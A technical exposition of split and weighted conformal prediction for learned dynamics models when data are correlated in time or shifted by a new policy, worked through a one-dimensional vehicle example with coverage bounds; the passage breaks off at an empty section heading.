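# Weighted and adaptive conformal inference for learned dynamics models when data are not exchangeable

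## Conformal prediction and why dynamics data break its assumption

Conformal prediction turns a model's point forecasts into sets of possible outcomes that contain the true outcome with a frequency the user picks in advance, say 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, good or bad, and for any finite amount of data, provided the data are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method between 1996 and 1999, and the simpler "split" version that most people now use followed in 2002, according to the historical notes in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022).

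Control engineers have become interested in conformal prediction because of learned dynamics models. A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action applied to it. For example, it might predict where a robot arm will be in a quarter of a second, given the arm's current position and the motor command. Today the model is often a neural network. A planner that uses the model to choose actions needs to know how wrong its predictions can be, but the classical tools for proving properties of controllers work poorly with large networks. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend conformal prediction instead, because it requires no assumptions about the network and little more computation than sorting a list.

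Data from a dynamical system are usually not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before it and a new controller takes the system to states it rarely reached under the old one. The proof of the guarantee is short, and going through it shows which step fails without exchangeability.

### The procedure

Take a data set of pairs, each with an input X and an outcome Y. Split conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) present it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, goes like this:

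1. Train a model f̂ on one part of the data and keep the rest out of training. The remainder is the calibration set, with n points.
2. Pick a score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error |Y − f̂(X)|. Compute it for every calibration point.
3. Pick a miscoverage level α, the frequency of misses one is willing to accept. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.)
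4. For a new input, the prediction set consists of all outcomes whose score is at most q. With the absolute error this is the interval f̂(X) ± q.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The formula uses n+1 rather than n because it counts the new point along with the calibration points. This correction is tiny for large n, but with 8 points and the same α, the formula requires a ninth score that does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible value. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration points for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

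The calibration points have to stay out of training because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Scores from the training data would be too small, and so would the threshold. When the calibration points are held out, the quality of the model affects only the size of the sets. A poor model has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals. Other scores produce intervals whose width varies with the input, with the same guarantee.

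### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the event that the prediction set contains the true outcome, or the frequency of that event. The target frequency is 1 − α, and the coverage gap is the amount by which the actual frequency falls short of it.

Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, and any dependence among them must be the same regardless of their order.

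Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new point. Suppose all n+1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal. When they are ranked from smallest to largest, exactly one score has any given rank r, so the probabilities that S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ have rank r add up to 1. Swapping two scores leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so these n+1 probabilities are equal, and each is 1/(n+1). The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

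Write m for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and assume m is at most n, since otherwise the set contains everything and coverage is certain. The new outcome lies in the prediction set when its score is at most the m-th smallest calibration score. That happens when fewer than m calibration scores lie below it, which is to say when its rank among all n+1 is at most m. Hence

P(new outcome in the prediction set) = m/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

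Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage, so the sets are hardly larger than necessary. Ties can only raise the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give essentially this argument in their appendix.

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to say that swapping scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It assumes nothing about the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution, so the method is general, but nothing else guarantees coverage when exchangeability fails. If a swap does change the joint distribution, the new score can be more likely to take some ranks than others. The procedure still returns an interval that looks the same as before, but the interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value at the stated rate.

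### A dynamics model as the predictor

For a dynamics model, the input is a state and an action, and the outcome is the next state. The score is some distance between the actual and predicted next states. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), for example, uses this set-up with recorded transitions as calibration data, and assumes that they are exchangeable with the transitions the robot will meet later.

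Whether that is plausible depends largely on the policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state. The logging policy ran during data collection, and the target policy will run afterwards, often because somebody used the model to design it.

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show what can go wrong:

x′ = x + u + w.

Here x is the state, u the action, x′ the next state, and w standard normal noise drawn afresh at each step. For example, x could be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, u a steering correction and w a gust of wind. Every policy has the form u = −kx, which steers back by a fraction k of the deviation. The logging policy has k = 0.5.

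Suppose the learned model is wrong and predicts 0.5x + u. It has the effect of the action right but gives the current state only half its true influence. Its error is

(x + u + w) − (0.5x + u) = 0.5x + w.

No model could remove the noise w. The other part of the error, 0.5x, comes from the model's inaccuracy and grows as the vehicle moves away from the centre.

How large the errors typically are therefore depends on which states the system visits. Under the policy u = −kx the state evolves as x′ = (1−k)x + w. If V is the variance of x, the next state has variance (1−k)²V + 1. After a long run the variance settles at the value that a further step leaves unchanged:

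V = (1−k)²V + 1, and so V = 1 / (1 − (1−k)²).

This is the one-dimensional case of an equation that Lee and Matni (2024) use for stable linear systems in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*. For k = 0.5, it gives V = 1/0.75 = 4/3, so the states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4/3. This distribution of the states the logging policy visits is called its occupancy.

The error 0.5x + w has variance 0.25 × 4/3 + 1, which is again 4/3, so its standard deviation is about 1.155. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the 90% radius is 1.645 × 1.155, or about 1.90. A large calibration set from the logging policy will produce a threshold close to this value.

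With u = −0.5x, the model's prediction 0.5x + u is zero in every state, so the model is useless on the logged data. Every prediction set is the interval from −1.90 to 1.90, which still has 90% coverage.

### Correlation in time

Suppose the logging policy stays the same and the calibration data come from one long run. Every error then has the same normal distribution, so nothing has shifted. Because the prediction is always zero, the error at each step equals the next state. In this system, successive states have correlation 0.5, and states two steps apart have correlation 0.25. Swapping the last two of three consecutive errors therefore changes the correlation between the first and second entries from 0.5 to 0.25. This changes the joint distribution, so the errors are not exchangeable. The scores, which are the absolute values of the errors, are not exchangeable either, because their squares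 have correlations of 1/4 and 1/16 at the same distances, and a swap changes those too.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a temperature forecaster that is calibrated during a long mild spell, when errors are small, and starts issuing intervals just after a sudden heat spike. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so the first test error is likely to be large and is not a random draw from the same pool as the calibration errors.

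*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) calls the naive use of errors from a trajectory "generally unjustified" for this reason. Lee and Matni point out that much of the earlier work in control avoids the problem by restarting the system many times and using independent runs. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) also takes this approach, and notes that the assumption becomes restrictive when only one time series is available.

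Coverage may still hold without the proof. The effect of correlation depends on how quickly the process's dependence on its past fades, which statisticians describe in terms of mixing. In the example system, it fades quickly under k = 0.5, and states ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.001. A calibration run of a few thousand steps should still give a threshold close to 1.90.

### A new policy visits other states

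Now suppose the target policy has k = 0.1, so it steers more gently. To exclude the effects of correlation, suppose also that the calibration points are drawn independently from the occupancy of the logging policy. The physics and the model are unchanged, so the error is still 0.5x + w.

The states, however, spread out much further. The variance formula gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The error variance rises to 0.25 × 5.26 + 1, about 2.32, and its standard deviation to about 1.52. The old radius of 1.90 is now about 1.25 standard deviations, and a normal variable stays within that distance of its mean about 79% of the time.

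| | Logging policy, k = 0.5 | Target policy, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the state | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Variance of the error | 1.33 | 2.32 |
| Coverage of the radius 1.90 | 90% | 79% |
| Radius needed for 90% | 1.90 | 2.50 |

The nominal 90% sets therefore miss about one time in five. More calibration data from the logging policy would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same threshold, 1.90. The vehicle is more than 2 units from the centre about 8% of the time under the logging policy and 38% under the target policy, and at that distance the model is off by 1 or more even without noise. The gentler target policy also raises the correlation between successive states from 0.5 to 0.9, so the dependence between states lasts longer.

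A model that predicted x + u, the correct rule, would have error w in every state. Its 90% radius would be 1.645 under both policies, so changing the policy would not reduce coverage. Coverage falls when the model's error varies across states and the new policy moves the system towards states where the error is larger. With a learned model of a complicated system, it seems safest to expect both.

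Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. It can happen without a new policy. Suppose an engineer calibrates on the first step of many independent runs that all begin at x = 0. The error there is w, so the radius is 1.645. Once the system has settled under the same logging policy, that radius covers only about 85% of outcomes. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues address this by drawing the calibration states from the settled distribution. If the system also starts in that distribution, their one-step guarantee holds at every fixed time. Changing the policy changes the settled distribution, so the calibration states would have to come from the target policy's settled distribution.

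The observation that a new policy undermines an old model predates its conformal version. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a helicopter. An expert's flights supply data near the desired path, but the learned policy drifts into regions where the model is inaccurate, and control suffers. Where data are scarce, the model may also badly underestimate the cost of going there, and a policy that minimises predicted cost will then steer the helicopter into those regions. In the vehicle example, k = 0.1 was an arbitrary choice, whereas a planner that relies on the model may well select the places where the model is too optimistic.

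On real robot data, coverage can fall by much more than 11 points. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) used a published network, unchanged, that predicts features of the next camera frame from recent frames and a robot arm's action. Their data were 192 recorded transitions in which the arm picked, pushed and folded things. They tilted the calibration draws toward small arm movements and the test draws toward large ones, where the network's errors tend to be bigger. Without the tilt, the nominal 90% sets covered 90.2% of outcomes. At three increasing strengths of tilt, coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

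Correlation in time cannot explain the fall in coverage to 55%, because Mittal and Gupta resampled individual transitions at random. They imposed the shift themselves and ran no new policy on the arm, so the result shows how a strong shift affects a real model's coverage, but not how strong a shift an ordinary change of controller would cause. Since the outcomes for a given state and action stayed the same, the calibration data still contain the relevant information in the wrong proportions, and reweighting them by a density ratio can in principle restore the target coverage.

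In practice, correlation and distribution shift tend to occur together. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which presents a planning method for learned dynamics, cites both as reasons not to assume exchangeability, since states and controls are correlated during execution and execution leaves the region covered by the training data.

### A change in the system itself

The rule x′ = x + u + w can also change. Suppose the logging policy k = 0.5 is still in use, but the steering motor wears out and delivers only half of each command, so that x′ = x + 0.5u + w. With u = −0.5x this becomes x′ = 0.75x + w, and the variance of the state settles at 1/(1 − 0.5625), about 2.29. The model still predicts zero everywhere, so the error is again the next state, with a standard deviation of about 1.51. The radius of 1.90 covers about 79% of outcomes.

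This is almost the same figure as for the change of policy, by coincidence, but the two changes need different remedies. The old calibration data still show correctly what follows each state and action under the gentler policy, but not with the worn motor, and reweighting old inputs cannot supply outcomes from the new system. An operator who sees only that a fifth of the outcomes fall outside the sets cannot tell which change has happened. Telling them apart requires comparing errors at the same state and action. At x = 2 and u = −1, the error centres on 1 with a healthy motor and on 1.5 with a worn one.

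## What a coverage guarantee can mean

A 90% guarantee from split conformal prediction describes an average over many calibration sets and many new points. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the vehicle is in only one state at a time. Researchers use "coverage" for at least four statements that average over different things, so it is easy to base a safety argument on the wrong one.

In the table, D stands for the calibration data, X for the new input, Y for its outcome and C(X) for the prediction set.

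| Notion | Statement | Averaged over | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | calibration data, new input, new outcome | nothing |
| Training-conditional | P(Y in C(X), given D) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ over D | new input, new outcome | calibration data |
| Conditional on the state | P(Y in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x | calibration data, new outcome | new input |
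| Long-run | the covered fraction of steps 1 to T tends to 1 − α | time steps | the whole data sequence |

Training-conditional coverage is also called PAC ("probably approximately correct") coverage. It has two tolerances, α for the miss rate on new points and δ for the probability of an unlucky calibration set. Long-run coverage involves no probability, and some methods achieve it on every possible sequence.

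If the data are independent, coverage in every state implies marginal coverage, by averaging over the states. The PAC statement nearly implies marginal coverage, since the chance of a miss is then at most α + δ. Marginal coverage does not imply coverage in every state, and it implies only a weak PAC statement.

A coverage guarantee can also be conditional on the whole history up to the present. With independent data, the new input is still random given that history. In a dynamical system, the last outcome is the next input, so the history includes the current state. Coverage given the history then means coverage in the system's current state, with the calibration set the engineer actually has. Ideally, a safety argument would start from this guarantee.

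### Luck in the calibration set

For independent data and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of coverage given D. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). This is because a threshold's coverage is the share of the score distribution that lies below it. The scores are uniform between 0 and 1 on that scale, and the ranked values of independent uniform draws have Beta distributions.

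With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, coverage varies across calibration sets with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. With 999 points, the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point.

An engineer who wants the PAC statement can pick a higher threshold. Taking the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, instead of the 90th, gives at least 90% coverage for about 97.5% of calibration sets. In the vehicle example, this increases the typical radius from 1.90 to 2.26.

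Marginal coverage alone is a much weaker guarantee. A 90% marginal guarantee can hold even if one calibration set in ten gives no coverage, as long as the others give full coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that full conformal prediction, which trains and calibrates on the same data, can come close to this. They construct an artificial score for which coverage is zero on nearly a fraction α of data sets. Lee and Matni remark that the marginal and PAC guarantees essentially imply one another. This is roughly right for split conformal prediction with a few thousand independent points, but can fail when the points are exchangeable without being independent. Reweighting the data can also make coverage more variable. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) reports heavier tails in the distribution of training-conditional coverage on four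 public data sets with weights that correct for a shift.

For a single trajectory, a coverage guarantee also has to specify which new point it covers. Suppose the vehicle's calibration run is long, gives a radius of 1.90, and ends at x = 3. A fresh transition from the settled distribution lies in the prediction set 90% of the time. But the next transition in the run starts at 3, so the next state is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 1 and lies between −1.90 and 1.90 only about 66% of the time.

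### Misses in rare, dangerous states

Suppose a system spends 5% of its time in a dangerous region, and its prediction sets never contain the outcome there but always contain it elsewhere. Marginal and training-conditional coverage are both exactly 95%, and so is long-run coverage if the system keeps visiting the region at that rate. Only the state-conditional guarantee rules this case out.

If a region has probability p, marginal coverage at level 1 − α guarantees coverage of only 1 − α/p inside it, or nothing when p is at most α. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25.

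The vehicle shows a milder form of the problem. Under the logging policy, the interval from −1.90 to 1.90 has the following coverage at different states:

| Current state x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the next state | 94% | 81% | 66% | 46% |

Marginal coverage is 90% because the vehicle spends most of its time near the centre of the lane. In states more than 2 units from the centre, coverage averages about 74%. Reliable predictions matter most for control when the vehicle is far from the centre, which is also where the intervals are least reliable.

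### Coverage without data

A predictor can meet a 90% long-run coverage target exactly without looking at any data, while producing sets that are useless to a planner. For example, it can output the set of all possible outcomes for nine steps, then the empty set for one step, and repeat. Its long-run coverage is 90% on every sequence, and its number of misses always differs from the target by less than one.

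This schedule fails the marginal statement at every tenth step, but a randomised version satisfies it at every step. At each step, independently of everything else, the predictor outputs the set of all outcomes with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a trivial solution. Its coverage is 90% marginally, given any calibration set, and in any state, and its long-run coverage tends to 90% by the law of large numbers. So none of the four statements guarantees that a prediction set is useful, and any claim about coverage needs an accompanying claim about set size.

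Ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target does not guarantee 90% long-run coverage. If the engineer fixes the threshold and then runs the system on independent points, the covered fraction tends to the coverage given that calibration set, which may be 87%. Adding each new score to the calibration set corrects this over time. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) quote a bound for this case. At step t, coverage given the past differs on average from the target by at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t, or about 1.7 percentage points at t = 1,000.

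The paper's result concerns methods that force long-run coverage to hold on every sequence, as adaptive conformal inference does by adjusting the sets after each hit or miss. Suppose the covered fraction over T steps must be within a constant times T^(−b) of the target, where a larger b is stricter. The paper compares such methods with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at each step, given the past. For b up to 1/2, a method can meet the constraint and, on independent data, still match the ideal predictor as closely as split conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor. For larger b, no method can do both, and the number of steps on which a method that meets the constraint disagrees with the ideal predictor grows at least like T^b.

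The ideal predictor misses at each step independently with probability 10%, so over 10,000 steps it averages 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must stay much closer to 1,000 has to make its sets too large or too small to offset earlier chance deviations. The nine-and-one schedule meets the strictest constraint, b = 1, but its coverage given the past is always 100% or 0%.

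*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for finite stretches of time, called empirical coverage. It requires that, with high probability, the fraction of points covered in a test stretch be at least 1 − α minus a small error. An operator can check this directly, but it too allows all the misses to fall in one region.

### Why no method covers every state

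Coverage in every state would include the dangerous region. If it held for every state and action, it would also hold under the covariate shift that a new policy causes. But when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee such coverage for all distributions and also return informative sets, as Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version, if a method has conditional coverage 1 − α under every distribution, its set at any input x contains any given outcome y with probability at least 1 − α. For real-valued outcomes, the set then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

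In the proof, we pick a state and an absurd outcome, say x = 2.7 and a next state of 500, and alter the vehicle's ordinary distribution of transitions so that, with a tiny probability ε, a draw is replaced by exactly this transition. A continuous distribution gives any single value probability zero, so in the altered system the state is exactly 2.7 only when a replacement has occurred, and the next state is then certain to be 500. The coverage guarantee must also hold for the altered system, so the method's set at 2.7 must contain 500 with probability at least 1 − α.

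But calibration data rarely show any difference between the two systems. A calibration set of n points from the altered system contains a replacement with probability at most nε. With 1,000 points and ε equal to one in a billion, this probability is at most one in a million. So on data from the ordinary system, the prediction set at state 2.7 must also contain 500 with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 1 − α. The same argument works for any other state and outcome.

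The method is therefore useless even when the true system is smooth and well behaved, because its guarantee must hold even if there are exceptions that could not have appeared in its data. The randomised everything-or-nothing predictor meets the bound exactly, so in this sense no method with the guarantee is more informative.

Conditional coverage becomes possible under assumptions about the distribution, such as the reasonable one that vehicles do not jump to 500 at one precise position. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of ordinary linear regression with normal noise, where the textbook prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input. The vehicle satisfies that model for independent transitions logged under k = 0.5, so regressing the next state on the current one would give 90% coverage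 even at x = 3. Barber and colleagues cite other work that assumes only smoothness and obtains conditional coverage in the limit of infinite data. Whether smoothness is safe to assume depends on the system. A robot arm's behaviour, for example, changes abruptly when the arm touches a table.

### Coverage over regions

A less demanding aim is coverage within every region of states that has probability at least p. A crude way to get this is to run split conformal prediction at miscoverage level αp instead of α. Even if every miss falls in one region of probability p, the miss rate there is at most αp/p = α. For 95% coverage in every region of probability 5%, this method's overall coverage level must be 99.75%. That requires at least 399 calibration points and, with normal errors, makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide.

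Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee must hold in literally every region. Their lower bound on the average set length matches what this crude method, or a randomised variant of it, achieves when the underlying model is good. Sets must be this wide because "every region" includes absurdly shaped ones. In any finite set of continuous data, all inputs differ, so one can draw a region that contains just the inputs whose outcomes were surprising. A method that covers well in all such regions must also cover the surprising outcomes, which requires wide sets.

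Coverage can be guaranteed within regions chosen in advance. If the regions do not overlap, one can compute a separate threshold from the calibration points in each, and the proof for exchangeable data then applies within each region. For the vehicle, 90% coverage in each region requires a radius of about 1.82 where |x| < 2 and 2.55 where |x| > 2.

The minimum of 9 calibration points for 90% coverage now applies to each region separately. Under the logging policy, it takes about 108 transitions on average to collect 9 points beyond 2 units, and about 17,000 to collect 9 beyond 4 units. The new, gentler policy (k = 0.1) spends about 8% of its time beyond 4 units, so it regularly visits a region with almost no calibration data.

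Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, show that this minimum applies to any deterministic rule that uses only the region's own points and must work for all exchangeable data. Suppose a region has 5 calibration points and one test point, and exactly one of the six has an enormous error. The chance that it is the test point is 1/6, which is more than 10%. The rule therefore has to return the largest possible set even when all five calibration points have small errors. A method that borrows data from neighbouring regions can do better, but using it requires some reason to believe that the regions are alike.

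Overlapping regions are harder to handle. Ten yes-or-no properties of a state, such as "fast" or "near an obstacle", divide the states into up to 1,024 cells, and calibrating each one would take at least 9,216 points even if they were spread evenly. Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for each of the original regions and, at a given state, use the largest threshold among the regions that contain it. The resulting intervals are close to the ones an engineer would choose with full knowledge of the errors in each region, provided the VC dimension of the family of regions is small compared with pn/log²n. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Meeting this condition can take a lot of data. For p = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the expression is about 6, while the family of all balls in a 12-dimensional state space has VC dimension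 13. This comparison is only rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified.

A more flexible approach comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

E[ f(X) · (1{Y in C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the outcome is in the set and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, the equation states that coverage in that region is 1 − α. Demanding it for every f is impossible, so they demand it for a finite-dimensional family, and they let the threshold vary with the input to achieve it. For a collection of m regions, overlapping or not, coverage in a region G then lies between

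1 − α and 1 − α + m / ((n+1) · P(X in G)).

The upper limit on coverage is looser for regions that contain less of the data. With 10 regions and 1,000 calibration points, coverage exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points in a region that contains half the data. For a region with 5% of the data, the limit is 20 points, which has no effect at a 90% target because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the prediction sets there may be far too large. A randomised version of the method has exactly the target coverage in every region.

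Later work varies what the family may contain and how closely coverage must match the target:

- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input, for example all transitions that end near an obstacle.
- *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) controls an average of the k-th power of the conditional coverage error. A larger k puts more weight on the states with the worst coverage.
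- *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) replaces the equation by an inequality with a tolerance, and extends the approach to structured data.
- *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) caps the functions f at a value K, where a larger K admits smaller groups. It quotes an earlier bound of Kd/(n+1) on the coverage error for a family of dimension d, so the error bound again grows as the groups shrink.

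Rare groups also get looser guarantees when several parties pool their calibration results without sharing the data. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) bounds each group's coverage within a band around the target, and the band is wider for rarer groups.

Nearly all of these results assume independent or exchangeable data. Oliveira and colleagues extend coverage over a limited family of regions to β-mixing processes, in which events far apart in time are almost independent. Their guarantee has an additional coverage gap that depends on how quickly dependence on the past decays.

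## Correlated data: how much coverage is lost

When all the calibration data come from one long run, the exchangeability proof fails even if the policy never changes, yet split conformal prediction often still works well. Several groups have explained this by bounding the coverage gap for systems whose dependence on past states fades quickly. With 1,000 transitions from the logging policy, the sharpest bound for ordinary split conformal prediction implies that the vehicle's gap is at most about 1 percentage point. These bounds do not apply when the policy changes, because they assume the test point comes from the same process as the calibration data.

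### How quickly a stable system forgets

A process is stationary if all stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution. Under a fixed policy, the vehicle's state is a stationary process once its variance has stopped changing.

To measure forgetting, statisticians use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Now cut a process in time and leave a gap of τ steps between past and future. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If β(τ) is 0.01, someone who treats the two as independent gets every probability right to within 1 percentage point. A process is β-mixing if β(τ) tends to zero as the gap grows. (Authors differ by one step in how they count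 the gap, which hardly matters in practice.)

Under the policy u = −kx the vehicle follows x′ = ax + w, with a = 1 − k. After τ steps,

new state = a^τ · (old state) + noise accumulated since.

The past affects the future only through the current state, so β(τ) depends only on the two states at either end of the gap. These states are jointly normal with correlation a^τ, because the old state's influence shrinks by the factor a at every step. For a small correlation r, the total variation distance from independence is about r/π, so β(τ) is about 0.32a^τ for long gaps.

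Lee and Matni give a more general bound. For a stable linear system with normal noise, β(τ) is at most a constant times ρ^τ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the system's matrix, the factor by which its most persistent component shrinks at each step. The calculations below use β(τ) = a^τ, which overstates the vehicle's dependence about threefold at long gaps. This value falls below 0.001 after 10 steps when a = 0.5 and after 66 steps when a = 0.9, the gentler policy.

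### Blocking

Keeping every 20th of 1,000 transitions from the logging policy leaves 50 points. Replacing one of them with an independent copy changes the probability of any event by at most β(20). Replacing all 50 changes it by at most 50 × 0.5^20, or about 0.00005, so they behave almost exactly like independent draws. The other 950 points form 19 more groups with the same property. A proof can treat the points within each group as independent and then combine the groups, a technique called blocking. Only the proof uses blocking, so the engineer still calibrates on all 1,000 points and does not have to choose a spacing.

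Oliveira and colleagues apply blocking to split conformal prediction. They replace exchangeability with the fact that the share of calibration scores below any given threshold stays close to its expected value. With m independent points, a share near 90% fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3/√m. If points τ steps apart are nearly independent, n correlated points contain roughly n/τ nearly independent ones, and the coverage gap is of order √(τ/n), up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large. With n = 1,000, mixing coefficients β(τ) = 0.5^τ and the best block sizes, the bound on the gap is about 0.28, so a nominal 90% set is guaranteed only 62% coverage.

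*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) proves a similar rate for Markov chains, processes whose future depends on the past only through the present, without requiring stationarity. The coverage gap is of order √(t_mix · ln n / n), where the mixing time t_mix is the number of steps the chain needs to come within 1/4 of its settled distribution in total variation from the worst possible starting state. The vehicle has no finite t_mix because the time it needs to return grows without limit as it starts further from the centre. Under k = 0.5, it needs about 20 steps to return from a million units off centre, and more from further out. Bounds in terms of β(τ) avoid this problem because they average over starting states.

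### A faster rate

Simulations suggest that the true loss of coverage is much smaller than a square-root bound allows. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) generated outcomes from a known function plus noise. Each noise term was the sum of t + 1 consecutive normal draws, so errors up to t steps apart were correlated. Over a million runs for each setting, nominal 90% sets fell short of 90% coverage by an amount roughly proportional to t/n.

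To explain this, they introduce the switch coefficient, which measures how much it matters to swap two stretches of a series after deleting the scores between them. Take ten scores S₁ to S₁₀, of which S₁₀ belongs to the test point, and delete five. One way leaves

S₁, S₂ | S₈, S₉, S₁₀

and another, with the later stretch moved to the front, leaves

S₉, S₁₀ | S₁, S₂, S₃.

Both shortened series consist of a stretch of two scores followed by a stretch of three, but one ends with the test score and the other with S₃. The switch coefficient for position 3 and gap 5 is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two series. It is zero for exchangeable data. If the process is stationary, it is at most 2β(5), because each shortened series is within β(5) of a pair of independent stretches.

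With n calibration scores and a gap τ, the proof goes as follows.

1. The prediction set contains the test outcome exactly when the test score is at most the (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores.
2. Delete τ scores so that the test score remains last. This moves the quantile by only a few ranks.
3. Switch to the other shortened series, which ends with the k-th score. The probability that the last score is at most the quantile changes by no more than the switch coefficient.
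4. Restore the deleted scores. Deleting and restoring together lower the quantile level by τ/(n+1).
5. Average over all positions k. In any list of numbers, at least a fraction p lies at or below the list's own p-quantile, so the average is at least 1 − α − τ/(n+1), minus the average switch coefficient.

For a stationary β-mixing process this gives

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ) }.

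The blocking proofs require the threshold to be close to its ideal value, and a threshold computed from n points is typically off by order 1/√n. But marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, so thresholds that are too high largely offset those that are too low. Step 5 uses a counting argument that holds however far off the threshold is, so no square root appears.

With n = 1,000 and a = 0.5, the best gap is τ = 10 and the bound on lost coverage is 10/1001 + 2 × 0.5^10, or about 0.012, so nominal 90% sets cover at least 88.8% of outcomes. With a = 0.9, the best gap is τ = 51 and the bound is about 0.060, so the sets cover at least 84.0%.

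Two common complications add terms to the bound. A predictor has memory L if it also uses the L preceding data points, as a network that takes in several past camera frames does. Consecutive scores then share inputs, and the bound becomes

min over τ of { (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) }.

The coverage loss from memory remains even when the data are independent. Training the model on the earlier part of the same run adds another complication, because the first calibration points resemble the training data. The proof then also sets aside the first τ* calibration scores, which adds 2β(τ*) and slightly increases the fraction.

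| Bound on the coverage gap, 1,000 calibration points, α = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on separate data, no memory | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Model trained on separate data, memory of 4 steps | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Model trained on the same run, no memory | 0.014 | 0.073 |

Barber and Pananjady also show that, when the scores are distinct, coverage exceeds the target by at most a similar amount, so correlation does not make the sets much too wide on average either. Only dependence among the scores matters, and it can be much weaker than dependence among the states. If the model of the vehicle were correct, for example, the scores would be independent and there would be no coverage gap.

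Without further assumptions, the bound can improve by at most a constant factor. For any b between 0 and 1, there is a stationary series whose bound is at most b and whose coverage, for continuous data, falls short by at least b(1 − α)/4. With probability 1 − b/4, the series consists of independent scores. Otherwise its scores rise steadily, so the test score is almost certainly the largest and the prediction set misses it. The series stays the same kind throughout, so β(τ) is close to b/2 at every gap. The construction therefore does not show that a stable linear system, whose β(τ) falls geometrically, can lose as much coverage as the bound permits. The simulation with summed noise is better evidence for that, because its coverage loss grew like t/n.

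### Thinning the calibration data

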